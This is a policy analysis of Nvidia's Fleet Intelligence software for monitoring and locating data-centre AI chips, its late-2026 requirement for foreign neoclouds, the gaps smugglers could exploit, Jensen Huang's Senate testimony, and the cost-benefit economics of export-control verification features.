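Nvidia has built software that lets data-centre operators monitor their AI chips and, according to the company, verify where they are. It first presented the software in 2025 as an optional tool for running a data centre. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The software can confirm the identity of Nvidia's newer chips, but a regulator would have to rely on Nvidia for much of the evidence about their location.

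### An optional tool for data centres

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software to estimate which country a chip was running in, and had demonstrated it privately to customers. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, operators would install a program on their machines, and the service would estimate location partly from how long those machines took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Ping-based location verification uses this kind of timing. The service drew on the confidential-computing features already in Nvidia's chips.

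Nvidia was more guarded in public. It told Reuters, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the software would help operators monitor the "health and inventory" of their chips. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip.

Soon afterwards Nvidia described the service in its own post. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the post, and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It had reason to reassure buyers, since China's internet regulator had summoned it over alleged backdoors five months earlier. But an optional tool does little against smugglers, who can leave it off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called this limit a catch.

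Nvidia released the service, named Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 and offered it free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre chips. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, had tried it early. Lambda's chief scientist praised it for catching failures and early warning signs, which suggests it was useful to honest operators for reasons unrelated to export controls. Nvidia benefits too, because it collects anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

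### How Fleet Intelligence works

An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. According to its documentation (NVIDIA, 2026), the agent records each chip's power use, temperature, speed, workload level, memory and errors, as well as the server's network traffic and installed software. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

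The service also runs attestation once a day, or whenever the operator requests it. The agent collects signed measurements from the chip, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and reports a pass or fail.

These checks do not cover all of Nvidia's chips. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on Blackwell and newer, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. An operator can therefore use the tool to monitor a Hopper chip such as the H100, but not to prove cryptographically which chip it is monitoring. The older A100 is not on the list of supported chips.

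Nvidia now describes the tool as a way to verify location, but how it does so is less clear. The timing method comes from press reports, and Nvidia's May post does not mention it or any other way of measuring location. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. A zone seems to be a label that somebody assigns when enrolling a machine, which would not be evidence that the machine is there.

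If the tool does use timing, its accuracy depends on where Nvidia keeps its servers. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the server would have to be very close to the chip.

### From partner status to a requirement

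Nvidia first attached a consequence to not using the software in the autumn of 2026. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The requirement did not apply to chip sales, so a company without that status could presumably still have bought Nvidia servers from another seller.

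Later that month, after BIS issued its remote-access rule on 19 November, companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. This condition is stricter than the rule, which requires a licence only for rentals above a threshold.

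On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds based outside the United States. It described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Voltgrid News reported that the company gave no start date. It is also unclear what would happen to a neocloud that refused, since many buy their servers from other manufacturers. Nvidia would probably have to make those manufacturers and their distributors apply the requirement too.

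Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number was growing. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's figure does not separate chips in the United States from chips abroad, so it gives little indication of how many the tool was monitoring in places such as Malaysia.

Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still where they were allowed to be. These visits can produce useful evidence, such as the count of Megaspeed's chips that Epoch AI used in its estimate.

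Nvidia also announced organisational changes. It was looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, a new role, who would report to both the chief executive and the board. Its chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence and national security would report directly to the chief executive. The vice president would lead a team of people who had worked in government. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the team will test the national security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. Earlier in the month, Nvidia had announced that its board had set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

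Martin also spoke to one of the companies affected, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, worried that the new federal rules would slow business with honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". But he did not object to the software. If promising to use it would help his customers get approval for chips, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". This is direct evidence from a company that sells in Malaysia, which the debate over lost sales has had little of. However, one supplier cannot speak for the region's buyers, and this one would profit from faster approvals.

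### Who the requirement leaves out

The requirement covers only neoclouds based outside the United States. It leaves out the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run far more chips. It also leaves out American neoclouds with data centres abroad. BIS likewise excluded buyers with US headquarters from its November licence requirements.

Distributors and resellers are a more serious omission. A shell company that resells its servers and disappears has no data centre in which to install the agent. Universities are not neoclouds either, and C4ADS found that they were one channel for chips reaching China. Megaspeed probably would have been covered, since it is a cloud company based in Singapore.

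Even a company that complies chooses which machines to enrol. The dashboard shows the machines that the operator has enrolled, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Suppose a neocloud buys 5,000 chips, sends 1,000 to China and installs the agent on the other 4,000. The dashboard would show 4,000 healthy chips and no sign of the 1,000 in China. To discover that those chips were missing, somebody would have to compare the dashboard with a reliable record of what the company had bought. The chip register that IAPS recommended is meant to provide that record.

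The tool cannot help with chips that smugglers have already moved, but it can show when an enrolled chip stops reporting. That would give BIS a lead if Nvidia passed the information on promptly. The announcement covers only audits, in which BIS would ask the customer for evidence, and includes no promise of automatic alerts.

### Could a regulator check the evidence?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can produce a cryptographically signed inventory report, which lets an outsider confirm that the service issued the report and that nobody has changed it since. Nvidia recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance. They would be better than a spreadsheet because a neocloud couldn't edit the list unnoticed before giving it to BIS.

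But the signature only shows that the report came from Nvidia, not that the list is complete or accurate. If a report gave a location, BIS would still need to know how Nvidia had determined it.

BIS could check a chip's identity with somewhat less help from Nvidia. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run themselves to check an Nvidia chip's signed measurements without sending them to Nvidia. The verifier still gets the expected firmware values from Nvidia and relies on Nvidia to confirm that the chip's certificates are valid. Some dependence on the chip's designer is hard to avoid, since only the designer knows what its firmware should look like.

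Location is harder to verify because the same exchange must both prove a chip's identity and measure its distance. Nvidia's description of the daily check does not include a time limit for the reply. A smuggler could keep a server in Singapore and connect it to chips in Shanghai. The server could fetch the chips' signed measurements over the internet and forward them to Nvidia a fraction of a second later. If the timing test covered only the server, the identity check and the timing test would both pass even though the chips were in China.

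The smuggler's trick would fail if each chip had to sign a fresh challenge from a nearby landmark server within a few milliseconds. Nvidia may already require this, but its public descriptions do not make clear whether it does. Nvidia could clarify this by publishing its method. BIS could then run its own landmark servers, or at least receive the raw round-trip times with the signed reports, and calculate the distances itself.

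The agent also runs on a computer that the customer controls, and the customer can modify the agent's open-source code. In an audit, BIS should therefore trust only data signed by the chip or measured by a server outside the customer's control. The temperature and workload readings described in the agent's documentation would be useful background, but the customer could probably fake them.

### What Huang told the Senate

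Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. News reports in November had revealed a relationship between him and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reportedly forced him to resign, then reinstated him 11 days later, according to Martin. Jensen Huang told senators he had never had any indication that she had such ties.

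Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. In his prepared statement, he said the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any business that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

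According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, Huang had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China, and he did not believe that Megaspeed had done so. The gap in Megaspeed's chip count makes his belief about the company hard to accept without an explanation of where the missing chips went.

Huang's account is also hard to reconcile with the new requirement. A tool for neoclouds will miss most smuggled chips if smugglers mostly get them from resellers further down the supply chain. But if neoclouds are a serious source of smuggled chips, Huang was probably too confident in Nvidia's customers.

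Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned Huang about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he replied. To his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to keep or hand over records either. Scott said in an opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

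In the announcement of 30 November, Nvidia supported a law giving BIS explicit authority for the remote-access rule. It also said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips companies can sell to countries of concern and how many. On smuggling, it promised more vaguely to work with them, which falls well short of endorsing the Chip Security Act.

### AMD, Intel and other chipmakers

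Nvidia's record matters most for smuggling because the large known cases involve its chips. Its competitors must also decide whether to build verification features before a law requires them. IAPS expected AMD's existing chips to support timing checks after a firmware update, as Nvidia's can. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) mentions in passing that AMD and Intel are developing tools to collect operating data from their chips. Such tools could support an inventory check, but an operator's heat and power readings do not show where a chip is.

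Intel's verifier is a finished product that already works with Nvidia's chips, but it checks identity and firmware, not location. This shows that one company can check chips designed by another. If a location condition applied to several brands, a shared verifier would spare BIS from learning a different system for each.

### The pressures at each step

Nvidia faced several pressures at once, and they changed over the year. The table lists those present at each step, without ranking them.

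| Date | What Nvidia did | Pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Demonstrated location software privately; described an optional monitoring service | Chip Security Act introduced in May but left out of that year's defence bill; Chinese accusations of backdoors; operators' wish to find faults and save power |
| May 2026 | Released Fleet Intelligence free of charge | Supermicro indictment and a 42–0 House committee vote for the Act, both in March; operators' continuing demand for monitoring |
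| Early November 2026 | Reportedly made registration a condition of partner status in South-East Asia | Three chip bills competing for a place in the defence bill; frustration in Washington over smuggling through the region |
| 30 November 2026 | Announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States | Remote-access rule in force for 11 days; US investigation of Megaspeed; reports about Huang; final talks on the defence bill; congressional questioning due to start the next day |

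Representative Foster's account that Nvidia privately considered tracking feasible also became public in mid-November, between the partner programme and the wider requirement, as Newsroom America reported. The last announcement came one day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House members then questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

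## Do licence conditions make the engineering pay?

Nvidia made its location software compulsory for some buyers when no general US rule required it, so a chipmaker can have reasons other than a licence condition to add such features. How much a condition adds to the incentive depends on the feature. Location software might cost about $1 million, which the profit on 58 extra chips would cover. Tamper-evident hardware could cost a hundred times as much and take years to reach a product, and US rules on AI chips have often changed faster than that.

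### The chipmaker's choice

A chipmaker gains from building a feature if:

N × m × q + A > C + D

N is the number of extra chips the company sells because of the feature, and m is the profit on each one, its price minus the cost of making it. q is the chance that the rule lasts long enough for those sales to happen. A is the losses that the feature helps to avoid, such as a fine, a refused licence or a ban on sales to a whole country, each weighted by how much less likely the feature makes it. C is the engineering cost, including anything the feature adds to the cost of each chip. D is the profit lost when buyers who distrust the feature go elsewhere.

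The examples below assume that a chip sells for $25,000, Burga's figure for the H100, and earns a profit of $17,500, or 70 per cent. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which would be $18,700 a chip. It forecast 71 to 72 per cent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so $17,500 is slightly cautious. Gross margin is the right measure because it excludes research and administration, which would cost about the same if Nvidia sold a few thousand more chips. But it is an average for the whole company, and a server maker or distributor may keep part of the $25,000. Most of the other inputs are illustrative.

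### Location software

Under Burga's certification scheme, a buyer could purchase up to 1,700 H100s a year if the chips were certified, and 200 if they were not. At $25,000 each, the extra 1,500 chips would be worth $37.5 million in sales and about $26 million in profit, enough to cover a $1 million software scheme 26 times over. If the rule had only a 30 per cent chance of lasting, the chipmaker would need to expect a still small order of 191 extra chips to break even, instead of 58.

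Higher estimates of the running costs don't change this result much. Three years of servers at Avellar's highest figure, $12.5 million a year, plus $1 million for firmware, would cost $38.5 million. The profit on 2,200 chips would cover that, and two buyers using their full caps would buy 3,000 more chips than before. The chipmaker could also stop renting servers if BIS dropped the rule.

Buyers' distrust of the check could cost a chipmaker far more than the engineering. If a chipmaker sells 500,000 chips a year to foreign buyers and loses 1 per cent of those sales to a competitor because buyers dislike the check, it would lose 5,000 × $17,500, or $87.5 million a year. The industry's objection is strongest here because nobody knows whether the true share is 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent.

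A voluntary scheme would limit the loss, because the chipmaker could turn on location replies only for customers who wanted easier exports. A mandate would apply the check to every foreign customer, but it would also bind all American chipmakers, so a buyer who objected would have to find a supplier outside the United States.

The formula leaves out the profit chipmakers would lose on smuggled chips. They earn money when those chips are first sold, and effective location checks would stop some of those sales. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is about 233,000 chips a year. If location checks prevented a tenth of that and no other buyer took the chips, chipmakers would lose roughly $408 million a year in profit. No company could defend those sales in public, and one that knowingly made them would be breaking the law. But a chipmaker that doesn't know about the smuggling still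 earns the money, which weakens its incentive to look hard for it. Nvidia has called the diversion found so far "insignificant", and if it is right, stopping diversion would cost it almost nothing.

### Tamper-evident hardware

Assume again that a hardware feature costs $100 million to design and test. The break-even is:

$100,000,000 / $17,500 ≈ 5,700 extra chips

If the rule has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, each extra chip adds only $5,250 in expected profit, and the break-even point rises to about 19,000 chips.

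These are small quantities for Nvidia, which spent $9.2 billion on operations in the October quarter, so $100 million is about one day's expenses. A new company that sells 50,000 chips abroad would have to sell 11 per cent more there to recover the same sum, even if the rule were certain to last. Any reward for costly hardware would therefore favour the biggest chipmaker, unless several companies shared a design.

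Other costs could easily exceed the design bill. Aarne and Petrie, writing about security strong enough for a treaty, use an overhead of 5 per cent of a chip's cost as an example, not an estimate. Adding 5 per cent to a $25,000 chip would cost $1,250, or $1.25 billion across a million chips. The chipmaker would need about 71,000 extra sales to cover that alone. The chipmaker could fit the feature only to chips for export, but it would then have to build, test and stock two versions of each product.

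The engineers probably worry most about delay. For a product that brings in $50 billion a quarter, a one-week delay to test the new enclosure would postpone about $3.8 billion of sales. Most customers will wait, but if a tenth of those sales never happen, the chipmaker loses about $270 million in profit, nearly three times the assumed cost of the engineering.

### If every chip sells anyway

When chips are scarce, a licence may not give the chipmaker an extra sale, although the examples so far have assumed that it does. Without a licence to sell a chip in Malaysia, the chipmaker would sell it to a customer in Texas, so the licence adds only the difference between what the two customers will pay. Assuming that difference is $1,000 per chip, a $100 million feature breaks even at 100,000 chips instead of 5,700.

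The real position is likely between these cases. The table shows how the break-even for the same feature changes with the share of newly licensed chips that would have sold elsewhere.

| Share that would have sold anyway | Average profit added per chip | Break-even | Break-even if the rule has a 30 per cent chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,500 | 5,700 | 19,000 |
| Half | $9,250 | 10,800 | 36,000 |
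| 90 per cent | $2,650 | 37,700 | 126,000 |
| All | $1,000 | 100,000 | 333,000 |

Location software could pay for itself even in the last row, at least on the lower cost estimate. At $1,000 a chip, 1,000 chips would cover the $1 million cost.

The evidence from late 2026 points to very strong demand but doesn't show that every chip sells. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to about 75 per cent. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. A company might do that because it is short of parts or because it wants to prevent a future shortage. Nvidia also says it supports "first and best access" to chips for customers in the United States and allied countries.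 This priority matters most when buyers have to wait for chips, and it would mean that some of the buyers who need licences are served last.

Scarcity also reduces the losses from distrust. If another customer is waiting, a buyer who refuses a chip because of its location check costs the chipmaker $1,000 instead of $17,500. If buyers refuse 1 per cent of chips, the loss falls from $87.5 million to $5 million. Chipmakers can't consistently argue both that easier exports are worth little because they can sell every chip anyway and that distrust would cost them a lot.

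A chip designed now will go on sale in two or three years, when the market may be different. Kerravala reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. If demand slowed, Nvidia could have more supply than it could sell. An additional market would then be worth the full margin on each chip, or even more, because much of the cost would already be committed. Permission to sell in more countries therefore offers some protection against a slump, though Nvidia may see little need for it when its sales have just doubled.

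### How many sales depend on a licence?

There is no public count of Nvidia's chips by the country where they run. The company used to report sales by customers' billing addresses and now reports them by the location of customers' headquarters, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report. The change ended its separate figure for Singapore, where it took in $104 billion from outside customers in 2025. Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion in the October quarter of that year, and at that rate Singapore accounted for a little under half of its annual sales.

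A location condition depends on where the chip ends up, which neither the billing address nor the customer's headquarters shows. Invoices to Singapore don't mean that half of Nvidia's chips went there, because the server can be shipped to a different country from the invoice. When sales are sorted by headquarters, an American cloud company's purchases for Malaysia count as American.

Sales to China now matter little to the calculation. Faisal puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips there at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2 per cent of revenue, and says the company has stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

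The share of Nvidia's data-centre sales that depends on a licence is probably well below 44 per cent. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion sold in the October quarter. They are mostly American, and BIS exempts buyers with US headquarters from the licence requirements it imposed in November. The other 44 per cent went to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses, many of them also American.

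Faster licensing could justify the hardware even if only a small share of data-centre sales needed licences. Two per cent of sales would be about 86,000 chips a quarter at $25,000 each, or 344,000 a year. If faster approval for chips with a security feature raised those sales by a tenth, the extra 34,000 chips a year would exceed the 19,000 needed to justify the hardware with a 30 per cent chance that the rule lasts, provided that most were sales Nvidia would not otherwise have made and the feature caused no delays. Sales to the smaller clouds and businesses also nearly tripled in a year, faster than Nvidia's data-centre sales overall, so Nvidia has a growing interest in smooth licensing for these customers.

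### Rules that last months and chips that take years

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and disowned it in May. According to Transformer, a major change to a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years. A chipmaker that started designing hardware for the rule when it was published would have had a product to sell between January 2027 and January 2028, by which time BIS had deleted the data-centre programme and the small-order exception. The investment would have been wasted unless the feature was also useful under another rule.

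A 30 per cent chance of lasting can sound pessimistic, but it needs no dramatic assumption. If a rule has a two-thirds chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving three years is:

0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30

IAPS thought chipmakers could roll out location software in six months, and the same rule has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving that long. Political instability therefore strongly discourages work on hardware but has little effect on software. Chipmakers can also recover more easily from a wrong guess about software, because most of the running cost ends when the rule does, whereas money spent on designing an enclosure is lost.

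Opinion in Washington has swung as well as the rules, so engineering plans based on the politics of one moment can prove wrong later. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks only made sense if the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, which it might not for much longer. By December 2026 Congress was close to barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

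A statute would be harder to undo than a BIS rule, so the Chip Security Act should raise q, but only for whatever Commerce requires under it. Commerce could accept pings in 2028 and only audits in 2030 without any change to the Act, and the chipmaker's investment depends on which Commerce accepts.

A chipmaker could also lobby for looser rules instead of building features to satisfy strict ones. Looser rules would make a certificate worthless, but the chipmaker would still welcome them because it could sell more chips. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, a different measure. If a campaign costs anything like Banks's figure, it is much cheaper than a $100 million enclosure and can pay off within a year.

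### Mandates, rewards and audits

A mandate puts far more money at stake than a reward. If a chipmaker exported a million covered chips a year and none could leave the country without a particular feature, $17.5 billion of annual profit would depend on building it. A reward that brought the company 30,000 extra sales would be worth $525 million. Burga hopes that rewards would start a "race to the top", with chip companies competing for access to more markets, and a certified rival could take some of the sales that an uncertified company hoped to make. But Nvidia's lead is so large that it can probably wait to see whether any rival gets certified first.

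Recent drafts of the Chip Security Act would accept substitutes for the feature. If a buyer can satisfy such a mandate with an audit, the feature is worth only the cost and trouble of the audits it replaces.

If 500 foreign sites each had two audits a year at $20,000 per audit, the audits would cost $20 million a year. Location software could do the same job for less, so it might find customers. A hardware feature that cost $100 million to develop would take five years to recover that cost, even if it replaced every audit. Seals would still require visits, because an inspector has to look at them. Buyers or exporters would normally pay the auditors, so the chip designer would benefit from the saving only if customers paid more for chips that needed fewer visits. American cloud companies that can declare that they still have their chips, without an audit, would save almost nothing.

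| Lever | What depends on the feature | Demand it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate that accepts only checks by the chip | Every covered export | Very strong |
| Mandate that accepts audits or company declarations | The cost and trouble of the substitute | Some for software, little for hardware |
| Easier exports for certified chips | The extra sales | Strong only where approval is otherwise slow, capped or uncertain |
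| Condition on an individual licence | Sales to that buyer | Strong, if BIS accepts no substitute |

The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because BIS could act on it without a new law. If BIS told a few large buyers in Malaysia or Singapore that it would accept only signed, timed replies, a chip designer that did nothing could lose those orders. The software costs little, so the designer would probably supply it. If BIS demanded tamper-resistant hardware instead, sales would stop for several years because no chipmaker could meet the requirement, and BIS would come under heavy pressure to back down.

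### Reading Nvidia's conduct

Nvidia may have decided to require the software for foreign neoclouds because it feared a coming law, because of damage to its reputation, or because the software cost little.

Low cost made it possible for Nvidia to act, but doesn't explain why it acted in November. The software had been free to use since May, and customers would have installed it without being told to if it had been attractive enough by itself. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even at $50,000 per data-centre chip, twice the price used above, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter would equal the price of about 2.2 million chips, so the software covered less than 5 per cent of one quarter's sales. Part of that revenue came from networking equipment, but voluntary take-up still looks modest.

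Nvidia's reputation was under extreme pressure that month. On 12 November the company announced Huang's resignation, citing personal behaviour that broke its code of conduct. Five days later its shares had fallen more than 36 per cent in a month, and it had delayed filing its full quarterly report (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). When the board brought Huang back on 23 November, it said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). The requirement came a week later, a day before Congress began questioning him. Nvidia had just needed that reassurance about its chief executive, so it had good reason to show Washington that it took smuggling seriously.

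But Nvidia had begun tightening before the resignation, which therefore can't be the only cause. Tom's Hardware reported its new condition for partner status in South-East Asia on 6 November. Negotiations over the defence bill and scrutiny of Megaspeed were both under way by then, so the timing doesn't show whether Nvidia feared a law or more bad publicity.

Ordinary licensing may have played a part too, since BIS's new licence requirements had taken effect 11 days before the announcement. If Nvidia hoped the software would speed up those approvals, this would be the nearest thing yet to a licence condition working as its supporters hope. But Nvidia's requirement also covers neoclouds in countries such as Germany, where most purchases need no licence, so licensing can't be the whole explanation.

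AMD is a useful comparison because it faces the same possible law without the same scandal. If AMD also makes location software compulsory before any rule requires it, fear of the law becomes the more likely explanation for Nvidia's decision. If AMD doesn't, the scandal probably mattered more.

Nvidia's next steps should also help show its motive. A company preparing for a law would want Commerce to accept its software as a compliant mechanism, so it would publish how the software measures location and extend its use to resellers' customers. A company mainly concerned with its reputation might never set a start date for the requirement and let it lapse once the hearings ended. If cost and usefulness were enough, Nvidia would have little reason to leave out American neoclouds, and operators would keep installing the software without being required to. If BIS made faster decisions for buyers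 who submit the software's reports, and more buyers then asked for it, that would point to licensing. Internal documents could settle the question sooner if the Senate Banking Committee obtains them.

On present evidence, some kind of political pressure best explains the timing, and the low cost made it easy for Nvidia to give way. The decision is also evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts of lost sales, because Nvidia is unlikely to have imposed the software on foreign buyers if it expected many of them to leave. It is only weak evidence that rewards work, since BIS had offered none. We can infer almost nothing from it about hardware, because Nvidia would have had to risk delaying a product launch instead of telling customers to install a program it already had.

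### What would make each feature pay

A chipmaker that expects any serious pressure over smuggling will probably find location software worth its engineering cost, and Nvidia has already built it. A licence condition can still change what the software does. Nvidia's version omits resellers and lets operators decide which machines to enrol, and Nvidia has no commercial reason to find machines that are not enrolled. BIS could require every chip on the buyer's invoice to send a signed reply within a time limit, with failures reported directly to the agency. Meeting that standard would cost the chipmaker little extra in engineering but more in lost sales to smugglers, which is a good reason for BIS to set the standard rather than leave it to the chipmaker.

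Tamper-evident hardware is unlikely to pay under the rules in force in December 2026 or under a law that accepts audits instead. To pay, it would need a reward that companies could not get through audits, announced at least one product generation ahead. Kerravala reports that Nvidia has set its roadmap through its 2028 chip generation, Feynman, so a feature that engineers have not started designing may have to wait for the generation after that.

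BIS could reduce chipmakers' risk by letting them invest in stages. Suppose a chipmaker can spend $10 million on a prototype and outside testing, and needs to spend the other $90 million only once it is clear that the rule will last. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, the expected cost is $10 million + 0.3 × $90 million, or $37 million, and the break-even falls from about 19,000 chips to 7,000. For this to work, BIS would have to publish the test before chipmakers commit to a design, and promise that a chip model that passes will stay easier to export for as long as it is on sale.
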